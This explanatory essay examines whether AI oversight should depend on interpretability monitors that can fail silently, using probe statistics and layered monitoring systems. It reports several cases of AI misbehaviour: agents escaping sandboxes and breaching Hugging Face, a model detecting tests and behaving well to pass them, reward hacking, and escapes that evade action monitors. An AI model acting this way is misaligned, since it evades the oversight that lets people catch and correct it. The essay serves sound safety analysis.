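# Should oversight of deployed AI depend on interpretability tools that can fail silently?

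## What interpretability monitors read, and what it means for one to fail silently

A large language model turns text into numbers and numbers back into text. It splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, usually several dozen. For each token, each layer produces a list of numbers, thousands of them in a large model, which the next layer takes as input. These numbers are the model's activations. A single number rarely means much alone, but the whole list carries a lot of information about the text, including its language, its subject and often whether someone is asking for help with a break-in.

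Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to understand this internal activity. Much of it is still laboratory work, but some of its tools now monitor models in public use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed tools that read Gemini's activations for signs that a user wants help with a cyberattack. This work informed monitors now running in the public product.

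A tool like that is an internal monitor. Text monitors are more common. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers typically have one AI model review another's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it plans. That works only as long as the writing is informative, and Anthropic's interpretability team worries that it is becoming less so. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A text monitor has to infer whatever a model leaves unwritten from what the model does, and this is the main reason for wanting a monitor that looks inside the model.

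### How a probe is built

The simplest internal monitor is a linear probe, a small classifier that uses the activations a piece of text produces to predict the answer to one yes-or-no question about that text.

Building a probe starts with labelled examples. A probe for harmful requests needs examples of both harmful and harmless requests, and the harmless ones should include some that look alarming. Another model often does the labelling. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* describes a probe for detecting conversations where a lot is at stake. GPT-4o assigned the labels, and human checkers agreed with 86.7% of them. The probe also learns from the roughly 13% they disagreed with.

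The developer then runs every example through the model and saves the activations from one layer, often one near the middle. The high-stakes probe used layer 31 of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Each token has its own list of numbers, so the developer has to combine the lists. The simplest method is to average them into a single list $\bar{x}$ for the whole text.

Next comes the fitting. The probe has one weight for each number in the list, together written $w$, and a constant $b$. It computes a score

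$$s = w \cdot \bar{x} + b$$

and squeezes that into a value between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. A standard procedure, logistic regression, adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ comes out near 1 on the harmful examples and near 0 on the harmless ones. Geometrically $w$ is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far a text lies along it. There are cruder ways to find a direction. For Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, took the difference between the average activations of two sets of simple synthetic code examples, and used the result to look for models that cheat on their tasks.

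Last, the developer picks a threshold $\tau$, which the fitting procedure does not set. If $p$ exceeds $\tau$, the probe flags the text, and otherwise nothing happens. Developers usually choose $\tau$ by trying thresholds on a separate set of examples until the number of false alarms is tolerable.

Probes take little extra computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) fitted a more elaborate probe to Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. The probe carries a running memory from token to token and has about 350,000 adjustable numbers. With an extra processor to run it, it cut the model's output speed by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.

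### Dictionaries, descriptions and audits

A probe detects only what its builder chose to look for. Two other families of tools are meant to avoid this limit by learning from activations without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a very large dictionary, in the hope that each entry will correspond to a concept a person can recognise. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained one at OpenAI with about 512,000 entries, of which 64 were active on any token. Probes fitted to the dictionary entries did better than probes fitted to the raw activations. The other family of tools describes activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues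 (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in English and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The descriptions are easy to read but can get details wrong. For example, given a passage about a royal dynasty, the tool may name a king whom the passage never mentions.

How much such errors matter depends on when people use the tool. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* separates auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it during use, and investigating incidents afterwards. An auditor can spend hours on a handful of transcripts, reread a strange description, and check it by another method. A monitor has to judge every request, usually with no human present and sometimes before the next word appears. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), which describes an open-source library for running probes on live models, distinguishes inline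 probes, which can stop an answer midway, from asynchronous ones, which run alongside the model and report later. In both cases, the monitor's output is reduced to an alarm or no alarm. The describing tool is awkward to use as a monitor because each description requires running a whole extra copy of the model.

### Recall, false alarms and AUC

Alfano and colleagues tested their probe on 1,000 harmful cybersecurity requests and 750 harmless ones. They had set the threshold beforehand so that it flagged at most 1% of harmless sessions in their own validation data. Their percentages translate into these counts:

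| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 676 | 324 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 15 | 735 | 750 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 676 out of 1,000, or 67.6%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 15 out of 750, or 2%. Lowering the threshold raises both. At a lower threshold, the same probe flagged 78.7% of the harmful requests and 5.7% of the harmless ones.

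Researchers often summarize performance across all possible thresholds with one number, the AUC ("area under the curve"; Alfano and colleagues write AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This probe's AUC was 0.962, yet it missed a third of the harmful requests at the setting in the table.

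A monitor can have a high AUC and still catch little at a low false-positive rate. AUC is the area under the whole curve of recall against the false-positive rate, which runs from 0 to 100%. The part below a 2% false-positive rate is only 0.02 wide, so it can add at most 0.02 to the total. A monitor that caught nothing until its threshold was loose enough to flag 2% of harmless traffic, and caught everything beyond that point, would still have an AUC of 0.98. Most of the area comes from thresholds nobody would use. Alfano and colleagues' probe led on full AUC, but when they scored only the part of the curve below a 10% false-positive rate, all three of the text monitors they compared it with outperformed the probe on these requests.

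A deployed monitor needs a low false-positive rate. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are harmful. At the rates in the table, the monitor catches about 68 of them and raises roughly 20,000 false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it would raise about 100,000.

These rates also depend on the cases used to test the monitor. At the looser setting, Alfano and colleagues' probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in their own long test sessions, but only 78.7% of the harmful single requests in the outside test. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold set on one dataset does not carry over to another, and that on a new set of prompts its probes flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. A developer's recall figure applies to the cases it was measured on, which may not resemble the traffic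 in deployment.

### What makes a failure silent

A monitor fails silently when it misses a harmful case and leaves no sign of the miss. It returns "no alarm", exactly as it does for a harmless case. Other failures are easier to notice. A false alarm interrupts a user or goes to a reviewer, so someone can examine it and count it as a mistake. A crash leaves an error message or a gap in the logs, so the operator at least learns that the monitor wasn't running.

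In the table above, the 324 misses and the 735 correct passes are in the same column. The researchers can tell them apart because they chose the requests and have the labels. The operator of a live system sees only the column totals, 691 flagged and 1,059 not flagged. A reviewer can sort through the flagged requests, but the others go ahead without review.

A monitor can fail badly without its alarm count looking unusual. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a million requests, recall on real traffic is 20% rather than the 67.6% measured in the test. The monitor now catches 20 harmful requests instead of 68, and the total number of alarms drops from about 20,066 to about 20,018, which is well within ordinary daily variation. Before the check, a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. If it isn't flagged, that chance falls to about 1 in 30,000 at the higher recall, but only to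 about 1 in 12,000 at the lower recall, so the operator learns almost nothing from the absence of an alarm. An operator who sees no sign of the failure and still relies on the 1 in 30,000 figure has false assurance, meaning more confidence than the evidence supports.

### Where the misses come from

Sometimes the monitor never ran on the case. In July 2026, AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wrote in its report on the breach, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), that its monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day earlier had it been running. A monitor that reads a model's activations can be absent in the same way, and as far as Henry could find in the published reports, nobody read the model's activations during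 the incident. Absence can also be partial. In the library that Khatri describes, an operator can set a time limit for an inline probe and choose whether a late verdict stops the answer or lets it continue. An asynchronous probe that falls behind discards the oldest activations in its queue by default. The library counts what it drops, so these misses are silent only if nobody checks the count. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators check separately whether monitors cover every place where a developer uses its models and whether they would detect a rogue agent there.

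In other cases the tool runs, but the signal is absent from what it reads. A probe reads only one layer or a few, and sometimes only certain tokens. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool to change the rhyme a model was planning, the edit worked only about half the time. One explanation they offer is that the plan mattered most at a layer other than the one they had edited. A sparse autoencoder can miss a concept because its dictionary may have no entry for it. Engineering mistakes can also hide the signal. Khatri points out that in one popular system for serving models, the obvious way to capture a layer's output picks up only one component of it, and a probe given the wrong numbers still returns a score. Even a correctly connected harm probe will miss an attack if the user splits it into innocent-looking pieces and the model never represents the whole as an attack.

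A tool can also misread a signal that is present, for example by averaging scores over tokens. Suppose 20 tokens in a 10,000-token document are plainly harmful and score +5 each, while the rest score −1. The average is −0.99, so the document passes. Kramár and colleagues ran into this dilution when they moved their probes from short inputs to long ones, and they addressed it by using the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average. A threshold carried over from the wrong dataset also causes misreadings, and an update to the underlying model may do so by leaving a probe out of date.

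These failures all produce no alarm, but they need different fixes. Developers can use logs and counters to detect that a monitor did not run. If the monitor ran but misread the signal, retraining may fix it, provided somebody finds examples of the error. Neither approach helps when the signal is somewhere the tool does not measure. The developer then needs a different tool or has to do without one.

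### How much rests on the tool

The harm from a silent failure depends on how people use the tool's output. They depend on the tool least when they use it only to suggest hypotheses. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. The team confirmed the cause by checking the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English with answers still in the original language. If the tool had missed the fixation, the investigators would have had one fewer lead, but nobody would have taken that as evidence that the model was sound.

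A developer can also use the tool as one safeguard among several, so that a miss does harm only if the other safeguards miss the same case. The number of safeguards can overstate the protection, though, because some check only the cases that another sends them. In one arrangement that Kramár and colleagues tested, a probe scores every request and sends only the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a language model to check. This keeps costs down, and the combination made fewer errors than either part alone. But if the probe scores a harmful request as clearly harmless, the language model never sees the request and can't catch the mistake.

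Oversight depends most heavily on a tool when a decision to deploy would be unjustified without the tool's result. One can test for this by removing the result from the argument for release and checking whether what remains still justifies the decision. For example, a developer might argue for releasing an agent on the grounds that, although it might deceive its operators and its written reasoning might not show it, a probe would catch the deception. Without the probe, the developer has no case for release. A tool can become this essential without anybody deciding that it should. If written reasoning becomes less informative, which is the concern Lindsey describes, text monitors will contribute less and oversight will depend more on the same probe, even though its recall has not improved.

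AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood". The dispute is over how much developers can reasonably depend on such a tool when nobody can directly observe its misses. It is disputed whether the tool should only suggest where to look, whether it can serve as one safeguard among others, and whether it could ever justify a deployment. Also in dispute is what evidence about the tool's recall would entitle a developer to move it from one role to the next.

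## The case for using them as one layer among several

The best-known hope for interpretability was that it would do much more than support other oversight methods. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he wanted the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI models. It would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users trick a model past its safeguards. A developer would scan a model, train it further to correct any problems found, and scan it again. Amodei expected formal tests of this kind to become a key part of how developers test and deploy the most capable models. The case for releasing a model would depend on the result of its scan.

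Amodei argues that good behaviour is poor evidence that a model is honest, because a deceptive model would try to look honest. Judging a model that way, he writes, is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists. What the model computes should be harder to fake, if people could read it. Anthropic had found more than 30 million concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its mid-sized models, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. He also cited an experiment in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

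Amodei strongly expected reliable diagnosis to arrive within five to ten years, and he gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He also thought it was too early for governments to require such scans, because nobody could yet say what the law should require. In December 2026, Lindsey described an interpretability team that had spent most of its history trying to understand models completely, but now gave more of its effort to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

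### What it is worth to find nothing

Neel Nanda runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks. He once shared the hope of fully reverse-engineering models, but he had given it up by July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for a podcast. That year he thought no current method, including interpretability, could provide highly reliable safeguards against a system much smarter than people. By "highly reliable" he meant something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

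Nanda accepted what Amodei said about behavioural tests, but he complained that people who distrust those tests often fail to hold interpretability to the same standard. The tools miss some concepts and misdescribe others. Researchers have no known correct answers to check against, so they cannot easily tell how much of a model they have understood. A model seems to contain many odd special-case rules as well as tidy structures, and Nanda could only guess that deception would be in the tidy part. A very capable model might even learn to arrange its computation so that a particular tool can't read it. All of this makes it very hard to prove that something is absent from a model, because even if an auditor had explained 99% of the model, it could still be in the remaining 1%.

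A detection should be interpreted differently from a null result. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent deceived its operators in a certain session, and has a tool that raises a false alarm on 1% of honest sessions. With these invented numbers, the tool's recall affects what the auditor can conclude from an alarm and from the absence of one to different degrees.

| Recall of the tool | Chance of deception after an alarm | Chance of deception after no alarm |
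|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 2% |
| 50% | 93% | 11% |
| 10% | 71% | 19% |

An alarm is strong evidence in every row, even when the tool misses nine cases out of ten, mostly because the false-positive rate is low. A developer can estimate that rate from ordinary traffic, where harmless sessions are plentiful. An alarm also gives the auditor something to investigate by other methods. When there is no alarm, the strength of the evidence depends on the tool's recall, which the operator of a live system can't observe.

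Nanda wanted to keep the tools and change what people expect of them. A probe can be useful without being more accurate than the other safeguards, as long as it carries some signal and makes somewhat different mistakes. How much protection the combined layers give depends on how much their mistakes differ in practice, which is a separate question. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, should help people muddle through if other techniques fill the gaps.

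This claim is much weaker than Amodei's and so easier to defend. If a probe turns out to miss half of what it should catch, it can't serve as a decisive scan, but it is still useful as one layer, though less so. This holds only if nobody assumes a model is safe because the probe flags nothing, and critics who worry about false assurance doubt that people will avoid that assumption.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

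In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues set out this attitude as a research programme in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They announced that they had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering, which still looked far out of reach, and would work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. They asked that every project have a "proxy task", an objective test on which success would mean real progress towards the larger goal. They advised starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading what the model writes, and building something more complicated only after those had failed.

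Their main example was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's usual tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them. Researchers at Anthropic then found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to the awareness of being tested, and subtracted it while the model worked, a technique called steering. With this awareness partly suppressed, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. The true rate may have been higher, since the suppression was only partial.

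The example fits the layered view because the researchers used an incomplete understanding of one direction in one model to repair a behavioural test, and the evidence of misalignment still came from behaviour. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on the same case and stressed that simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

The team had also spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, the dictionary-building networks described earlier, and had judged them largely by how accurately they rebuilt activations from few entries. Nanda, Engels and colleagues concluded that they had learned little from this measure about whether the dictionaries were useful. In a practical test, they expected a probe built on a few dictionary entries to handle unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. OpenAI's Tillman and Mossing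 had found an advantage for probes built on dictionary entries, so the evidence is mixed, but Google DeepMind's result is a reason not to assume that a monitor people can understand is also more robust.

One commenter on the post complained that large parts of AI safety research no longer even aim for something that could solve misalignment, and that pragmatic interpretability was another step in that direction. Another replied that most progress comes from marginal improvements, which can add up to major reductions in risk. The layered view depends on the second commenter being right, at least about the systems that developers are deploying now. Nanda was pessimistic that any method could reliably safeguard against superintelligence, so his case for imperfect layers is strongest for the powerful but fallible systems that come before it.

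### Why the other layers are getting weaker

Nanda did not put interpretability first among safeguards when he made these arguments. Having one model read another's written reasoning, or chain of thought, seemed to him an easier win, and many researchers agreed. In July 2025, Mikulik and colleagues described written reasoning in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* as a unique opportunity to catch a model's intent to misbehave. They warned that it might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their development decisions would affect it.

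Fourteen months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Lindsey notes that OpenAI itself assessed Astra's written reasoning as less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. According to OpenAI, Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, the company did not intend this, and the model's thinking has not moved into a hidden layer (Mills 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder. He had put his name to the 2025 warning (Constantin 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*).

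A study that OpenAI published in November suggests why the decline may continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) tracked two abilities that make written reasoning less useful to a monitor: solving problems without writing out the steps, and controlling what the reasoning text contains. Models that predict text better, and models with certain changes of architecture, are better at reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, can increase control over the text, and so can training on text that other models produced. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. But developers want better prediction and more reinforcement learning for their own sake, so to stop the trend they would probably have to give up some capability or find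 a new technique.

AISI has found the same direction of change in models from more than one developer. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in AISI's tests GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model tested earlier had got beyond about 6 minutes. When told to leave certain content out of their reasoning, recent models did better than older ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. That experiment shows what models can do when instructed, but AISI gave no figure for how often they do it in ordinary use.

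Monitors that read only a model's actions did worse too. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while one of these monitors checked their actions. In the most weakly guarded sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the runs in which the model refused, which were 64% of its total, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. According to 凤凰网科技, the monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. But an action monitor that misses almost half of the simpler ones can't fully make up for written reasoning that has become less informative.

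AISI had predicted much of this in May. In *Loss of Oversight* (2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues concluded from 25 expert interviews and the research literature that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers intervene. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

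This strengthens the case for adding internal monitors, and Lindsey says it is one reason building and deploying them has become more urgent. It doesn't show that they can replace the monitors they would supplement. In its summary of the May report, AISI judged that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems, but that newer ones are not mature enough to make up for the erosion it expects. It also said that current models' interpretable internal representations may not last. The experts it interviewed disagreed about whether monitoring and blocking actions would be enough to prevent harm. If it is enough, the loss of written reasoning matters less and a replacement is less necessary.

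### Whether internal signals add anything

The case for layering depends on activations containing information that a text monitor would not have, and there is direct evidence that they sometimes do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their describing tool in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. A monitor that read only the transcript would have found no statement of that belief. They corroborated these findings with independent methods. Goodfire reports that its probes can detect, in real time, a clear internal signal in models that are cheating on their tasks, though it sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in that result.

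The sceptical reply is that information inside a model is of little use to a monitor if there is a simpler way to get it. *Rogue AI agents*, an essay on whether watching agents' visible behaviour is enough, argues that showing something to be interpretable does not show that it improves safety over behavioural checks. In the comparison by Alfano and colleagues described earlier, every text monitor they tried did better than their probe at low false-positive rates on an outside set of requests.

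That would be a serious problem for someone who wanted to replace text monitors with probes. The case for layering depends on whether adding a probe improves on text monitors alone. A less accurate probe can still help, either by catching cases the text monitors miss or by making it affordable to use them well. Most of the evidence from deployed systems so far is about affordability.

### Misuse probes at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

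Reading everything that AI agents write is expensive. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes the evidence as about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, plus 1.2 million file fragments from a message board that the agents had set up. METR's staff could not read it all themselves, so they used AI models, which cost roughly $400,000. They also had to ask OpenAI to raise their processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. METR was investigating a single incident after it happened, whereas a live monitor has to keep up with everything the agents write.

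Monitoring for misuse has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because every request needs a check. The January 2026 issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, featured two systems that deal with this by combining probes with language models. One was the work on Gemini by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The other was Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026), which defends Claude against jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into helping with something it should refuse. A language model trained to spot jailbreaks can be effective, but one about as capable as the model it monitors could double the compute needed to answer a request, while a probe adds almost none.

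Using the cheap monitor to decide when to run the expensive one saves money. In the earlier example, the Gemini probe settled the clear cases and sent about 8% of requests to a language model. If checking every request with the language model would double the cost of running the system, checking 8% of them would add about 8%.

It is more surprising that the combination also made fewer errors than the language model alone. The two differ only on the 92% of requests where the probe's decision stood, so the probe must have made fewer errors on those requests than the language model would have. The language model must have done better than the probe on the uncertain 8%, or the combination would not have beaten the probe alone. So on the cases that Google DeepMind tested, each monitor was right in some places where the other was wrong. An ordinary probe therefore provided the partly independent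 signal that Nanda hoped for. *AI Safety at the Frontier* similarly concludes from both companies' systems that adding probes can cut costs dramatically and also lower the error rate.

Earlier probe designs failed when the inputs changed. Kramár and colleagues could correct the dilution problem in long documents only after testing long inputs and seeing the failure. A cascade makes such a failure worse, because the language model never receives the documents that the probe wrongly clears. A developer who puts a probe that uses little compute first therefore needs some way for requests to reach the language model even when the probe clears them.

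### OpenAI's layered system

On 29 October 2026, three months after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI described a system that monitors its internal AI agents and includes such a route. According to *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the system is meant to find misaligned or unauthorised behaviour early enough for people to step in before it becomes a serious incident.

Activation probes come first, in what OpenAI calls layer 0. According to *Rogue AI agents*, they inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. Whatever they flag goes on for deeper inspection, along with a random 5% of the activity they do not flag. Layer 1 is an AI reviewer that examines this material. Layer 2 is an investigative agent, layer 3 is an automated investigation, and human responders come last. The stages are ordered roughly by the resources each check requires. Probes can look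 at everything because they use little compute, while people can look at very little, so each stage has to reduce the amount of material for the next.

The 5% sample deals with silent failure more directly than the rest of the design does, because OpenAI would otherwise have no regular way to learn what the probes had missed. The reviewer sees about one miss in twenty, and OpenAI can estimate the rest from that. If the reviewer finds two bad cases in a week's sample, the best guess is that the probes missed around 40.

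Sampling works much better for common failures than for rare ones. If the probes miss 40 separate cases in a week, there is a 13% chance that the sample contains none of them. That chance rises to 60% if they miss 10 cases, and to 95% if they miss a single catastrophic one. The estimate also depends on the reviewer recognising bad cases, so activity that neither the probes nor the reviewer flags will stay hidden however much OpenAI samples. Still, sampling reveals some misses that would otherwise have left no trace, and OpenAI can use them to improve the probes.

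OpenAI tested the system on recorded incidents. It flagged 79.6% of them as urgent and 91.4% for misalignment review, so it missed roughly one in twelve for review. That would be a poor result for the only safeguard, but it is useful for a system that operates alongside ordinary security measures. The result calls for some caution because the test includes only incidents that someone eventually noticed, and a monitor is most likely to miss the ones that nobody has noticed. OpenAI also uses simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat the system. These can reach some of the cases that the record leaves out.

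The figures measure the combined result of several layers, so they could look good even if the first layer, the probes, were weak. Random sampling alone could account for much of the result. If an incident consisted of 50 separately sampled pieces of activity, the 5% sample would have a 92% chance of including at least one of them, even if the probes had flagged nothing. A capable reviewer might then recognise the incident from that piece. To find out what the probes contribute, OpenAI would have to run the same incidents with the probes switched off, pass on an equal amount of randomly chosen activity in place of what they would have flagged, and count how many more incidents got through.

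## The case against resting decisions on them

OpenAI passes a random sample of unflagged activity to a reviewer because it can't assume that whatever its probes let through is harmless. Critics of internal monitors doubt that developers will always be so careful. Their main worry is false assurance, and the argument for it has four steps:

1. People read a monitor's silence as evidence that nothing is wrong.
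2. The weight of that evidence depends on the monitor's recall.
3. Nobody knows the recall on the cases that matter most.
4. A developer who assumes a high recall anyway gains confidence that the evidence doesn't support, and uses it to justify deploying the model more widely or relaxing some other safeguard.

If all this is right, a monitor that catches some real problems can still leave people worse off than having no monitor. The second step of the argument is arithmetic, but the others are claims about people and about missing evidence, and some are better supported than others.

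### What silence is worth

Let $p$ be the probability of a problem before the check, $r$ the monitor's recall and $f$ its false-positive rate. A monitor stays silent either because it misses a real problem, which has probability $p(1-r)$, or because there is no problem and it raises no false alarm, which has probability $(1-p)(1-f)$. The probability of a problem after silence is therefore

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

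Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new agent will deceive its operators, and has a monitor with a false-positive rate of 1%. If the monitor has 90% recall and raises no alarm, the probability of deception falls to 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.891), or about 1.1%. If its recall is really 50%, the probability falls only to 0.050 / (0.050 + 0.891), or about 5.3%. A developer who wrongly assumes 90% recall will believe the check has cut the risk to about a ninth of what it was, when it has cut it only to about half.

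Raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 10% moves the second answer only from 5.3% to 5.8%. This is unfortunate, because the false-positive rate is easier to measure than recall.

A developer who is uncertain about recall can still avoid false assurance. If they think that 90% and 50% are equally likely, they can put the average, 70%, into the formula and get 3.3%. False assurance arises when they use the recall measured on a test set as if it applied to every kind of problem.

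A long run of silence can mislead even more. Suppose the monitor checks the agent five times with a recall of 50%, and each check has an independent chance of catching deception. Five silent checks bring the probability that the agent is deceptive down to about 0.4%. If instead the monitor always catches some kinds of deception and never catches others, and any deception by this agent is equally likely to be of either kind, the probability after five silent checks is still about 5.5%. The developer would then learn hardly more from a month without an alarm than from a day without one.

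A monitor that misses harmful models can increase expected harm if the developer takes its silence as a reason to expand deployment. Suppose harm grows in proportion to the number of users, and the developer withholds any model that sets off the alarm. With a recall of 50%, the monitor halves the expected harm. If the developer then gives the model three times as many users because the monitor stayed silent, expected harm rises to 1.5 times what it would have been with the original number of users and no monitor. A developer who assumed a recall of 90% would have expected it to fall to 0.3 times that level. At 50% recall, more than doubling the number of users outweighs the monitor's benefit.

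### Problems that nobody had thought of

A developer can measure recall only on cases that someone has collected and labelled, and people collect examples of the problems they already have in mind. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, an article on OpenAI's alignment blog, argues that some "unknown unknowns" appear only once a model is put to the full range of real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), for example, reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks exposed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model, then used those failures to write new evaluations. Those evaluations can measure how well OpenAI detects the failures it now knows about, but they will not cover the next new kind.

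OpenAI's evaluations tested behaviour, but an older experiment tested whether tools for explaining models could reveal a fault that their users did not suspect. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied image classifiers that relied on spurious signals, features that predict the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to it. They planted the signals themselves. For example, they put a hospital's tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so a model learned to estimate bone age partly from the tag. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

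To confirm that a model was faulty, the researchers added the signal to images that lacked it and counted how often the prediction switched to the class associated with the signal. They called a model faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time and normal if less than 10%. Then they tried three kinds of tool. One highlights the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, another measures how much the prediction depends on a concept that the user names, and the third ranks the training examples by their influence on the prediction.

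The highlighting and concept tools could detect the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew what to look for, but both struggled with the blur. The highlighting tools also tended to mark the tag even when a normal model was ignoring it. When the researchers left the spurious signal out of the list of concepts, the concept tool's results for faulty and normal models were statistically indistinguishable, so a user would have seen no sign of a problem.

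Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds for deployment. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious signals and left the rest unwarned. The median answers for the faulty models were as follows:

| What participants saw | Unwarned | Warned |
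|---|---|---|
| Highlighted image | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |

No unwarned group conclusively rejected the faulty models. Among the warned participants, only those with the concept tool did.

Like a probe, the concept tool uses labelled examples to find a direction in a model's activations. It helped people who already knew which concept to test, which is a reason to expect probes to miss many problems that nobody has named. Unwarned participants gave the faulty models a median rating of 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one, so the study doesn't support the claim about unearned confidence. The explanations made participants somewhat more cautious, but not enough to reject the models.

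These were small image models, and researchers disagreed even about those. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another way to score explanation tools when the user doesn't know the spurious signal, and its subtitle suggests that some of these tools may be effective. The results from Adebayo and colleagues are therefore better evidence that a tool can miss an unsuspected fault than that interpretability tools in general must do so.

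### Relying on a system that reports no problem

People who have an automated alarm may stop checking for the problems it is supposed to detect. Psychologists who study automated aids call it an omission error when someone overlooks a problem because the aid did not report it, and they distinguish this from following an aid's bad advice.

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI helped consultants on many tasks. On a complex managerial task beyond the AI's ability, however, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those who worked without it. That fits the idea that people rely too heavily on AI, but these consultants had answers from the AI, so the experiment is better evidence about bad advice than about omissions. It doesn't measure how much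 less carefully people look when a monitor raises no alarm.

The failure of the British Post Office's Horizon system was closer to an omission, and its consequences were much worse. The accounting software, in use from 1999, produced false discrepancies that led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches. Bajaj (2026) points out in *Evaluation Blindness* that the Post Office did audit the accounts, but the audits assumed the software's output was correct. They therefore gave no sign that the software was wrong.

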